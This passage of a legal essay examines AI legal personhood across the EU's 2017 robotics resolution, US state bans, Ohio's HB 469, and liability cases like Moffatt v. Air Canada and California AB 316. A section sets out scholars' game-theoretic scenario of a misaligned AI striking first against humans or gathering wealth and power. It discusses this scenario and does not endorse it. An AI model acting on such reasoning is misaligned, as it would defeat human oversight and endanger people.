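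The members never set out the argument in this form, and paragraph 59(f) does not say that the option follows from the recitals. But without the recitals it is hard to see why anyone would want the option.

Some robots do learn and decide, but fewer than the recital suggests. Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, pointed out in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, that surgeons steer most surgical robots by remote control and pilots do the same with most drones. The study addressed Delvaux's draft, but the adopted text has the same problem. The recital also fails to distinguish robots that learned before sale from robots that go on learning. Only continued learning fits recital AI, which concerns robots that "autonomously learn from their own variable experience". Yet in paragraph 1 the Parliament made self-learning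 an "optional criterion" for a smart robot. A robot that learns nothing after sale could therefore count as smart, although the main reason for worrying about smart robots would not apply to it.

The definition of autonomy is better than its reputation. By calling autonomy purely technological, the members gave no grounds for inferring that an autonomous robot answers for its choices. Nevejans approved of the definition because it shows that the autonomy does not come from any consciousness in the machine. She also accepted the term "autonomous robot". She objected only to the words "or influence", because a robot that decides on the basis of its sensors is always under external influence, but the Parliament kept the words.

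Recital AB's claim that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool depends on the word "autonomous". If one replaces it with "automated", the claim is less convincing, since few people would say that a dishwasher is less of a simple tool because it is more automated. The original wording is more plausible because a robot that picks its own route is not much like a hammer. But plenty of things that are not simple tools are not persons either. Delvaux's draft had listed natural persons, legal persons, animals and objects as the possible categories for robots. A dog, for example, is not a simple tool, but the law does not treat it as a person and instead makes its keeper pay for the damage it causes.

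The claim that ordinary liability will not suffice is the weakest of the five, for reasons the Parliament itself gave. It noted in recital AD that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and in recital AE that the rules on defective products and on harmful use already apply to robots. A robot's unpredictability can defeat a claim that depends on fault, but not a claim of strict liability.

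Some difficulties of proof remain. The members complained that under the EU's 1985 product liability directive a victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Nevejans thought the directive might cover more cases than they feared, such as those where a producer gave too little warning or fitted poor safety systems. She gave the difficult example of a self-learning robot that several shops rent in turn for demonstrations. Each shop teaches it something, it injures a customer, and nobody can work out whose teaching was to blame. She proposed that the firm that rents out the robot should be liable unless the evidence points elsewhere. This is a sensible solution, and it does not require creating a new legal person.

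### Would an electronic person have helped the victim?

Suppose the doubts above are mistaken and there is a gap. A delivery robot, which the law now treats as an electronic person, knocks down a cyclist. Her injuries cost her 60,000 euros, and she sues the robot. It has only the money that somebody put aside for it, so if that comes to 20,000 euros, she is 40,000 short. The law could let her claim the rest from the maker or owner, but then she could have sued them in the first place. If it does not, the robot's legal status has mainly protected the maker and the owner. In paragraph 52 the Parliament ruled out limiting compensation for personal injury merely because the harm came from a "non-human agent", so under its own proposal somebody else would have had to pay the rest.

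The main advantage of an electronic person is that the victim knows whom to sue, without having to choose between the programmer, the manufacturer and the owner. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian social democrat, supported studying the idea as a way to compensate victims, according to the European Parliament's record of explanations of vote (2017). But the other options in paragraph 59 offer the same advantage. Points (a) to (d) cover compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who pay into it, and the choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot. Under point (e), each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund. An injured person can already trace a car's insurer through its number plate, without the car being a legal person.

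In paragraph 56 of the 2017 resolution, the members also noted that, for the time being at least, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The resolution's annex, which sets out what the requested directive should contain, recommends compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons.

### A bolder draft

*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), the draft of May 31, 2016, had gone much further. Nevejans finished her study that October, and most of it is a reply to the draft. She called the idea of electronic persons "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She argued that if a human stands behind the electronic person, as humans stand behind every company, the law has created an elaborate fiction for nothing. Otherwise a machine, "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will", has to act in law by itself, which she thought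 impossible within the 10 to 15 years that the draft was meant to cover.

The half of the dilemma about companies is too hasty. Companies are useful fictions because they pool money and limit what their owners can lose, but an electronic person might limit its owners' losses too much. Her remark about machines that act by themselves is a little dated now that AI agents can use software tools for hours without supervision, though they still do so on somebody's behalf.

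She also worried about what rights would follow, such as whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. These examples sound silly, and legal personality does not carry a fixed set of rights. A company, for example, can own a building but cannot marry. But her worry had some basis in the draft, because Delvaux wanted electronic persons to have "specific rights and obligations" and suggested that a robot's fund might receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services.

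The term Nevejans criticized most sharply was "smart robot". The phrase is harmless to engineers. A 2012 international standard used it for robots that sense their surroundings and adapt, such as an industrial arm with a camera, and South Korea already had a law on "intelligent robots". But Nevejans thought that in Europe, with the Golem and two centuries of stories about creations that turn on their makers, a statute on smart robots would frighten some people and disappoint others, who would buy one and find that it was not smart in the human sense. She also objected that if special liability rules applied only to smart robots, every lawsuit might have to begin with an expert's opinion on whether the robot was smart. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots.

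By the time of Delvaux (2017), in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament in January, the recitals on liability had nearly reached their final wording. The main differences between the first draft and the adopted text are these:

| Matter | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
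| Robots' decisions | "Independent" | "Quasi-independent" |
| Ordinary liability rules | Insufficient. New rules should focus on how a machine can be responsible. | Perhaps insufficient. New rules might clarify the liability of "various actors". |
| A robot with more autonomy or ability to learn | Other parties have less responsibility. | The robot's trainer has more responsibility. |
| Strict liability | The normal rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate |
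| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | A duty to make good damage, "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
| Payments to robots for their services | Could go into the robot's fund | No mention |

As the row on autonomy and learning shows, the members kept the draft's premise that some robots are autonomous and learn, but almost reversed its conclusion. Suppose a firm trains a warehouse robot for six months, and the robot then works out a shortcut of its own and runs over a worker's foot. Under the draft, the robot's ability to learn would reduce the responsibility of most of the people involved, though not of its "teacher". Under the adopted text, it would increase the responsibility of the firm that trained the robot. The change is fairly good evidence that the words did not determine who should pay.

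Paragraph 59(b) of the resolution still provides that the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation, but the rest of the sentence, on the robot's investments and donations, was deleted during editing. Nevejans had asked the committee to drop the expression "robots' liability" because it implies that the robot itself is liable. The resolution's main text now uses "civil liability for damage caused by robots" instead, but the annex still uses "the liability of robots".

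### How many members voted for it?

Sources give at least three different counts of the vote. The European Parliament's press release (2017), issued that afternoon, gives 396 in favor, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The procedure file, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* (2017), which reproduces a statement by the campaign group Europe for Family, gives 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions.

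The resolution passed by every reported count, but the counts add up to different totals (604, 609 and 618), so misplaced abstentions cannot explain the differences between them. Members voted many times on this text, and Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists separate roll calls on recitals AB, AC, AD and AF, which include several steps in the argument above. The other figures may come from one of those partial votes. The count for the whole resolution was most likely 396 to 123, because the press office and a news agency both reported it at the time, though the agency may have taken it from the press release.

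Europe for Family was more seriously wrong about the content of the resolution. It announced that members had voted to create a legal identity for robots, and that manufacturers, owners and users would escape responsibility. The members had voted to ask for a study, and paragraph 56 of the resolution puts responsibility on humans.

In the plenary debate the day before, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record (2017), Delvaux opened by saying that robots are not humans and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction" because robots are not humans. That objection fails, because companies are legal persons without being human. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, made a better objection. She did not want people to become passive users who shift all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers, and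 she opposed strict liability for the same reason. Carlos Moedas, who spoke for the Commission, listed the EU laws that already applied to robots and said that the Commission was reviewing the product liability directive, but he did not mention electronic persons.

Agence Europe reported that Delvaux was bitter after the vote because the majority had rejected her proposal for a debate on a universal basic income.

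### What happened to human control?

In recital I of the 2016 draft, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people did not prepare, she wrote, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps its ability to ensure the survival of the species. Nevejans repeated the point and suggested that the proposed European robotics agency should identify dangerous areas of research, such as robots that copy themselves, so that governments could regulate them.

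The adopted text keeps only one part of the draft's warning about AI: recital P, a single clause on the possibility that AI will eventually overtake human intelligence. By January 2017, before the plenary vote, the committee had already cut the references to this happening within a few decades, to loss of control and to the survival of the species. Electronic persons, which may seem the more fanciful idea, stayed in the text with qualifications.

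The Parliament did, however, add a demand for human control that was not in the first draft. In paragraph 3 it considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Taken literally, this is a very strong demand, but the annex contains no matching duty for the directive. The closest provision is in a model license for designers, under which they should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. The accompanying code of conduct for engineers is voluntary.

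Paragraph 3 did not directly create a legal duty, because the Commission did not propose the directive on robotics that the Parliament had asked for. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed four years later, introduced a requirement for human oversight, but only for high-risk systems rather than for all intelligent machines.

### How the idea ended

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, opposed legal status for robots and AI in an opinion of May 2017. Its main reason was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Liability law gives manufacturers a reason to build safe machines, and that reason weakens if the machine is liable instead. This seems a better argument than most arguments about human dignity, because it would hold even if nobody found the idea of electronic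 persons offensive.

In April 2018, 162 experts sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. According to Hansens's *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, they thought the proposal wrongly assumed that liability for a robot's damage would be impossible to prove, overestimated what robots could do, and took a view of them "deformed by science fiction". Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of her report. The Parliament had asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status but had not called for one. She added that she preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it.

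Delvaux was right about the wording of the resolution. But the experts' complaint about liability fits recital AF, where the members stated that the traditional rules "will not suffice". It fits her first draft even better, which had called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts.

The Commission had meanwhile sought advice from a group of liability specialists, the New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In November 2019 the group concluded that there was no need to give autonomous systems legal personality. It argued that the harm they cause can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies have taken on, and that where it cannot, new duties for those people and companies are a better remedy than a new kind of person. The group also saw the problem that faced the cyclist above. An electronic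 person would need its own money, that money would cap liability, and victims would then go to court to reach whoever stood behind it, as creditors sometimes do with companies.

The Parliament itself gave up the idea on October 20, 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI. The rapporteur this time was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. Members said AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. They attached a draft regulation that proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and a presumption of fault for operators of other systems. The draft kept the word "autonomous" but defined it more modestly. In 2017 it had meant acting independently of external control or influence. In the 2020 draft it described a system that is not limited to its instructions, but whose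 behavior is still constrained by the goal it was given and by its developer's design choices.

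## Why are American states declaring that AI is not a person?

When the European Parliament gave up on electronic persons in 2020, no country had created one. The closest case was Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia said it had made a citizen in 2017, but the Saudi government never released any document to support the announcement (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). American state legislators began to forbid AI personhood anyway. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, count twelve states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022, and four that have enacted one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

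### Rivers, orangutans and weather

The first bill had little to do with AI. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, proposed that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects" should not have personhood. This wording could have excluded humans, who are animals, and corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week she introduced a substitute that said "nonhuman animals" and preserved the status of companies and towns. The governor signed it that March.

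Nichols was mainly responding to two campaigns. One seeks legal personhood for animals, and the other, the "rights of nature" movement, wants the law to give rights to rivers and forests, as New Zealand has done with the Whanganui River. Nichols said that the agriculture industry had brought the matter to her attention. When a colleague asked for examples of harm elsewhere, she described an orangutan that had supposedly kept its legal personhood when it moved from Argentina to Florida, and a planned robot brothel in Texas whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found that an Argentine appeal court had already struck out the ruling on the orangutan's personhood. He also found no sign that anybody in the Houston controversy over the brothel had mentioned rights for the robots, and the city council had banned such businesses.

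North Dakota followed in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, the bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said he was acting because groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out the state legislatures". His colleagues then replaced the bill's prohibition on AI personhood with a general definition of "person" for the state's code. Alexander and Caviola count the law among four bans on AI personhood, but Liebman, who traced the amendment, does not regard it as a ban.

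Walt Brooks's 2024 bill in Utah bars every court, agency and legislature in the state from recognizing legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing. AI heads the list, which also includes weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Brooks argued for the bill by talking about a river in Brazil, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo and dairy cows. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and three months later a state representative introduced a bill against what he called a "radical, anti-development agenda". *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's article in The Regulatory Review, recounts these events and finds that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all reproduce Utah's eleven categories and definitions.

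The vocabulary of AI had almost no legal effect in these early texts. Without the words "artificial intelligence", Idaho's sentence would still include "inanimate objects", and a judge would probably put a computer program in that category. Idaho's law does not define AI.

The word "person" caused the trouble because its legal sense is wider than its everyday one. Brooks told a Senate committee that his bill identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it". Michael Kennedy, a Utah senator, asked how one would give a cow a driver's license, but a corporation cannot have one either, and it is a legal person in every state. Davis writes in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that Utah law treats pets as persons for one narrow purpose, so that money left for a dog's care is spent on the dog. Critics of the word "autonomous" worried about the same kind of slide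 between an everyday sense and a legal one. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, the same states have declared embryos to be people, which suggests that their legislators use the word "person" to settle who matters morally.

### From rivers to chatbots

Since 2025 most new bills have dealt with AI directly, and sponsors have given different reasons. One is liability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", Rost reports. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes him comparing AI with a hammer and mentioning people who try to marry their AI companions and wonder whether such systems are sentient.

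Another reason is religion. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has appealed to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human", presumably referring to Balaam's donkey in the Bible. Some legislators also say the bills would protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. This is the least convincing reason, because lonely children don't consult state law when deciding whether a chatbot is their friend.

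Human-like language did matter here, but mostly outside the law. Users talk about chatbots as companions and spouses, and Anthropic has called the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". Legislators are responding to such talk, so their bills mention "consciousness" and "self-awareness" only to deny that AI has them. The worry about liability would exist without this vocabulary.

Alexander and Caviola did not list any state in the lower part of this table as having enacted a law by September 1, 2026.

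| State | What the text does | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, nature, nonhuman animals and objects | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's code | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars personhood for eleven categories | Law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Bars AI personhood | Became law in 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bars AI personhood | The House passed it in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2; not law by September |
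| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient, with rules on property, office and liability | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| Missouri | One bill copies Utah's list, another declares AI non-sentient | Not law by September 2026 |
| Washington and South Carolina | Copy Utah's list | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Declares AI not conscious and bars it from marriage and other legal rights | Not law by September 2026 |

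The votes are lopsided. Tennessee's was 93 to 2, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) also mentions a bill in Pennsylvania. Ohio's bill is the most detailed of those whose text was available to compare with the short early laws, and it is also among the slowest. No committee has reported it out, according to the Ohio General Assembly's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

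### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software, a machine or a system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving", which produces outputs by data-driven algorithms, "rules-based logic" or any other computational method. Like South Korea's definition, this one describes AI by its likeness to humans. Because it includes rules-based logic, it arguably covers a pocket calculator. This breadth does no harm where the bill denies AI personhood, but it matters more in the oversight sections, which require owners to supervise any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety.

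Ohio law would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", and nobody could grant them personhood or consider them to have consciousness or self-awareness. Because it would not be a person, an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. It also could not own a house, a patent or a bank account, and whatever it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

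This last rule closes a gap in the laws already in force. Alexander and Caviola point out that those laws do not address whether AI agents may run a company. Because a company is a legal person, somebody in Idaho might try to use one to give AI agents some of the benefits of personhood that the state's ban denies them.

Under one section of the bill, labels such as "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" do not by themselves reduce an owner's or developer's liability. "Aligned" is a term from AI safety research for a system that pursues the aims its makers intended, and the drafters evidently expected companies to use it as an excuse. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that nobody specifically programmed, but it never uses the term again, so the definition has no effect.

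### What would change for an injured person?

Suppose a clinic in Idaho uses a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot tells a patient to take twice the correct dose, and he spends a week in the hospital. He can sue the clinic for carelessness, and perhaps the chatbot's maker for supplying a defective product. He cannot sue the chatbot, but he could not have done so before 2022 either. Idaho's law does not make carelessness or a defect easier to prove. It also does not settle whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service, which could decide his case. Alexander and Caviola say that question is still open in American law.

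Kaste (2026) reported in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that families of the victims of a mass shooting in Canada had already sued OpenAI over the killer's exchanges with ChatGPT. A ban on AI personhood might help such families if the company argued that the chatbot itself was the wrongdoer. But that argument is weak wherever the chatbot has no legal status, and California's AB 316 excludes a similar defense without relying on personhood.

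If the same patient lived in Ohio and House Bill 469 became law, he would not clearly be better off. "The owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm it caused, even if somebody misused it. The clinic employed the chatbot, but the patient typed the question, so the clinic's lawyers could argue that he was the user. The developer would be liable for negligence or a defect. But the bill also counts anyone who "creates" an AI system as an owner, so the developer may also be responsible as an owner. A court would have to decide who was responsible, and the declaration that the chatbot is nonsentient would not help it do so.

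Another section is more useful to him. If the company that made the chatbot turned out to be an empty shell, he could hold its parent company liable by showing that somebody had deliberately underfunded the chatbot's maker to avoid paying damages. European critics worried that electronic persons could be underfunded in the same way, but the problem can also arise with ordinary companies.

### The challenge in Utah

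These laws mainly affect judges, who in American states can develop the common law case by case. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality, so a sudden change seemed unlikely. But a ban prevents judges from extending it, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, objected to this when it sued Utah on January 29, 2025.

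In its complaint, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) called the law an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions". It argued that the legislature may create law, but that the state constitution's separation of powers bars it from taking over the judges' role in common-law cases. The group also argued that the law was vague, but did not ask the court to decide that any animal or machine has rights. The State of Utah (2025) moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the group lacked standing (a sufficient stake of its own in the case) and that the dispute was a political question.

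In May 2025 the trial court dismissed the complaint because it was not a matter the court could decide, so the constitutional question remains unanswered. Rost still describes the case as pending, but Liebman cites the dismissal order. The law and the challenge were both about animals, and AI was incidental to both.

### Should the law ever treat an AI system as a person?

Lawyers were debating whether AI could be a legal person long before the state bills, and many set aside the question of whether machines feel anything. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, whether a program could be a trustee, someone who manages money for another person's benefit. He considered two obstacles. A trustee who mismanages the money has to repay the loss, which Solum thought insurance could cover. A trustee also needs judgment when something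 happens that the person who set up the trust did not foresee. That obstacle is harder to overcome, though the program could be limited to simple trusts and a human could make the difficult choices.

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed treating some programs as agents in the legal sense, which doesn't require them to be persons. When a shopping program buys something within its authority, for example, the contract would bind the person who uses it. Chopra and White thought that personhood might come later, as a legal decision rather than a factual discovery.

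Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted in 2017 that the law could make a machine a person, but argued that it should not. They warned that people would use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability, and that the machines might violate others' rights with no effective way to hold them to account. A company can be fined too, but its managers fear lawsuits and prison. Alexander and Caviola concede that deterring a company ultimately depends on the people in it. They reply that an AI agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a judge could threaten to take these away, whether or not the agent can feel fear. That might work for an agent with stable goals, but they admit that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would influence a real system.

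Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing from the risk posed by a capable AI system whose aims conflict with human ones. If humans can switch the system off at will and it can own nothing, it has little to gain from cooperating, and each side has a reason to strike first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a fight in which both strike is worth 1 to each, striking an unprepared opponent is worth 5, and being struck without striking back is worth 0. Each side then does better by striking, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), although both would prefer peace to a fight.

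If the AI system can own property and make enforceable contracts, and trade is worth an extra 1 a year to each side for ten years as long as nobody strikes, then peace is worth 13, which is more than 5. Each side does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to do so. This argument concerns private-law rights and gives no reason to let an AI system vote.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a successful strike is worth only 5. If a system became powerful enough that a strike was worth 50, ten years of trade would not restrain it, and the wealth it had earned by trading might help it strike. Alexander and Caviola also worry that a rogue agent could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and political power, though they add that a sufficiently powerful one might manage this without any legal status. Copying adds to the problem, since one company could produce an enormous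 number of digital "persons", all of whom would claim the vote if personhood came with it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant or withhold separately. In maritime law, a creditor who cannot find a ship's owner can sue the ship itself and have a court seize it. The law could similarly let people sue an AI agent that runs on rented servers with no traceable owner, and take its assets, without giving it the other rights of a person. This is the best argument for a limited legal status, because the usual alternative, requiring the owner to insure the machine, fails when nobody can find the owner. An opponent could answer that courts can seize assets and shut down servers without calling anything a person. That is largely true, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether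 to use the word "person".

If an AI system could suffer, it would have a moral claim to protection whether or not its personhood was convenient for anyone else. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He thinks that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that none of the state laws has a built-in way to be corrected. He suggests a sunset clause that would end the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

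Alexander and Caviola also want to keep the question open. They do not think today's language models should be persons. They would replace the broad bans with narrow ones on what people actually fear, such as AI systems voting or marrying humans, and would test limited kinds of legal status on a small scale.

Rost overstates his case when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by a majority vote. Supporters of a ban can also argue that granting personhood would be harder to reverse than withholding it, since an AI person with money could pay to defend its status in court. This seems a fair reason to withhold personhood for now, at least while there is usually a maker or operator to sue. It does not justify declaring AI nonsentient, because a legislature's power to decide who may hold rights does not let it determine by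 vote whether a machine feels anything. Ohio's clause against holding an AI system liable would work equally well without the declaration.

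## What happens in law when someone says the machine acted by itself?

People who tell a court that a machine acted by itself usually want a practical result. A buyer may want to get out of a purchase that a program made, a company may want to avoid paying damages for a harm, or an owner may want a patent on what the machine produced. The state bans on AI personhood have little effect on these disputes, because courts could already settle them under ordinary law. In the best-known cases, the party who argued that the machine acted independently lost.

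### Contracts that no human has read

Computers were making contracts long before chatbots. In the 1990s a car maker's computer could order parts from a supplier's computer, which could confirm the order, without anyone reading either message. This worried lawyers because a contract is supposed to be an agreement between people. In response, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states to adopt, defined an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to messages, without an individual's review. Section 14, as enacted in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law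 in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer.

An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In their official comment, the drafters called it a machine and a tool, and wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". They thought that within the useful life of the act, somebody might build electronic agents that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. In that case, they wrote, courts could interpret the act's definition of an electronic agent to recognize the new abilities.

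The drafters did not explain what difference that would make. Their definition already fits a program that learns, because it requires only that the program work without an individual's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* accordingly applies the act to today's AI shopping agents. But the drafters' reason for holding the user responsible is fragile. They reasoned that a tool has no will, so somebody will eventually argue that the user is not responsible for a machine with something like a will.

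That argument would fail even if the machine had a will. A shop assistant has one, and when she quotes a customer the wrong price in the course of her work, the shop is usually bound by it. Employers answer for their employees because the employees act for them, and the same reason applies to a shopping program, however independent it is.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, avoided the difficulty by choosing different words. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it the next year with a guide for legislators. The project grew out of a 2018 Czech proposal about smart contracts and AI, but the finished law contains neither term. It uses the term "automated system" for a system that can carry out actions without a human having to review them or step in. According to the guide, the drafters did not call these systems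 "autonomous", "to avoid the implication that they have an independent will". For the same reason, they wrote "action" instead of "decision".

The change of words does not narrow the law. According to the guide, "automated system" is meant to include everything that other international texts call an AI system, as well as simpler programs. The drafters did recognize one difference between AI and older software: nobody can be sure what an AI system will do in a particular case. They therefore provided that a system may be "deterministic", so that the same input always gives the same output, or "non-deterministic".

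Suppose a bakery's ordering program buys 50 kilograms of flour from a mill every week, and one Monday it orders 5,000. Under Article 7 of the model law, the order belongs to the bakery because the bakery uses the system, and the bakery cannot disown it merely because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the mill cannot rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it. A mill that has delivered 50 kilograms a week for three years ought to notice an order a hundred times larger. A new supplier might not, and could then hold the bakery to the order.

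A judge has to decide only what the bakery and the mill could reasonably expect, a question courts have long experience with, and need not attribute any intention to the program. The rule's main weakness is that a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and UNCITRAL marked Article 8 as optional.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give bereavement reductions after the trip, and it refused to pay. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online.

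According to the tribunal's written reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". The usual account, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) repeats from the BBC, is that the airline itself called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The most famous example of a company blaming its AI may therefore be an unsympathetic paraphrase.

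Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The case is weak evidence of how courts would treat a serious version of the argument, because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts and the airline barely argued the point. But the argument would have been bad even without a chatbot. If a human at the help desk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline could not have avoided liability by pointing out that the employee made his own decisions.

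### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The section's definition of AI closely resembles the OECD's.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat from Sacramento, introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025. The original text covered only those who "developed or used" AI. By June legislators had added "modified", which brings in firms that adapt someone else's model. The law firm Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the maker of the underlying model to the business that offers the finished product to customers.

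TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim but feared that judges would use it to exclude any evidence a defendant offered about its AI system, including evidence on whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether other people were also at fault. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), TechNet thought this could amount to strict liability for any harm allegedly connected with AI.

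The Senate committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still offer evidence against it. On September 2, 2025, the Senate amended the bill to make this explicit. The new subsection lets a defendant present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes the amendment as a clarification, which seems right, though it was a useful one. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

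### What does the law change?

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument, and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's, in a Canadian case. The Assembly's analysis calls the final bill "largely preemptive" and notes that nobody has tested the defense in court. Baker Botts thinks that the defense was always doubtful and that the law spells out what judges would probably have decided anyway. The bill's two sponsors did not really dispute this. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that ordinary product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace, and wanted to avoid another such wait.

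In an example from the Assembly's analysis, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars and, to save money, doesn't test how it handles construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data and speeds the car up, and the car severely injures a pedestrian. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the accident and that she suffered a loss.

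A defendant would use the argument about autonomy to dispute causation. In law, an independent event can sometimes break the chain of causation between one person's carelessness and another's injury. If a driver leaves his car unlocked and a thief runs somebody over with it, a court may decide that the theft, not the unlocked door, caused the injury. A company might have argued that its software was an independent cause in the same way, but AB 316 rules out that argument.

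AB 316 does not stop a defendant from arguing that nobody could have foreseen the error. A lawyer who would once have told the jury that the software acted autonomously can now say that it passed every reasonable test and that its response to the road closure surprised all the experts. This keeps most of the old argument's force. Neither version would help much in the Assembly's example, because the company had skipped the tests. If it had tested properly, the pedestrian's negligence claim might fail with or without AB 316. The pedestrian might still have a claim for a defective product, but the law does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

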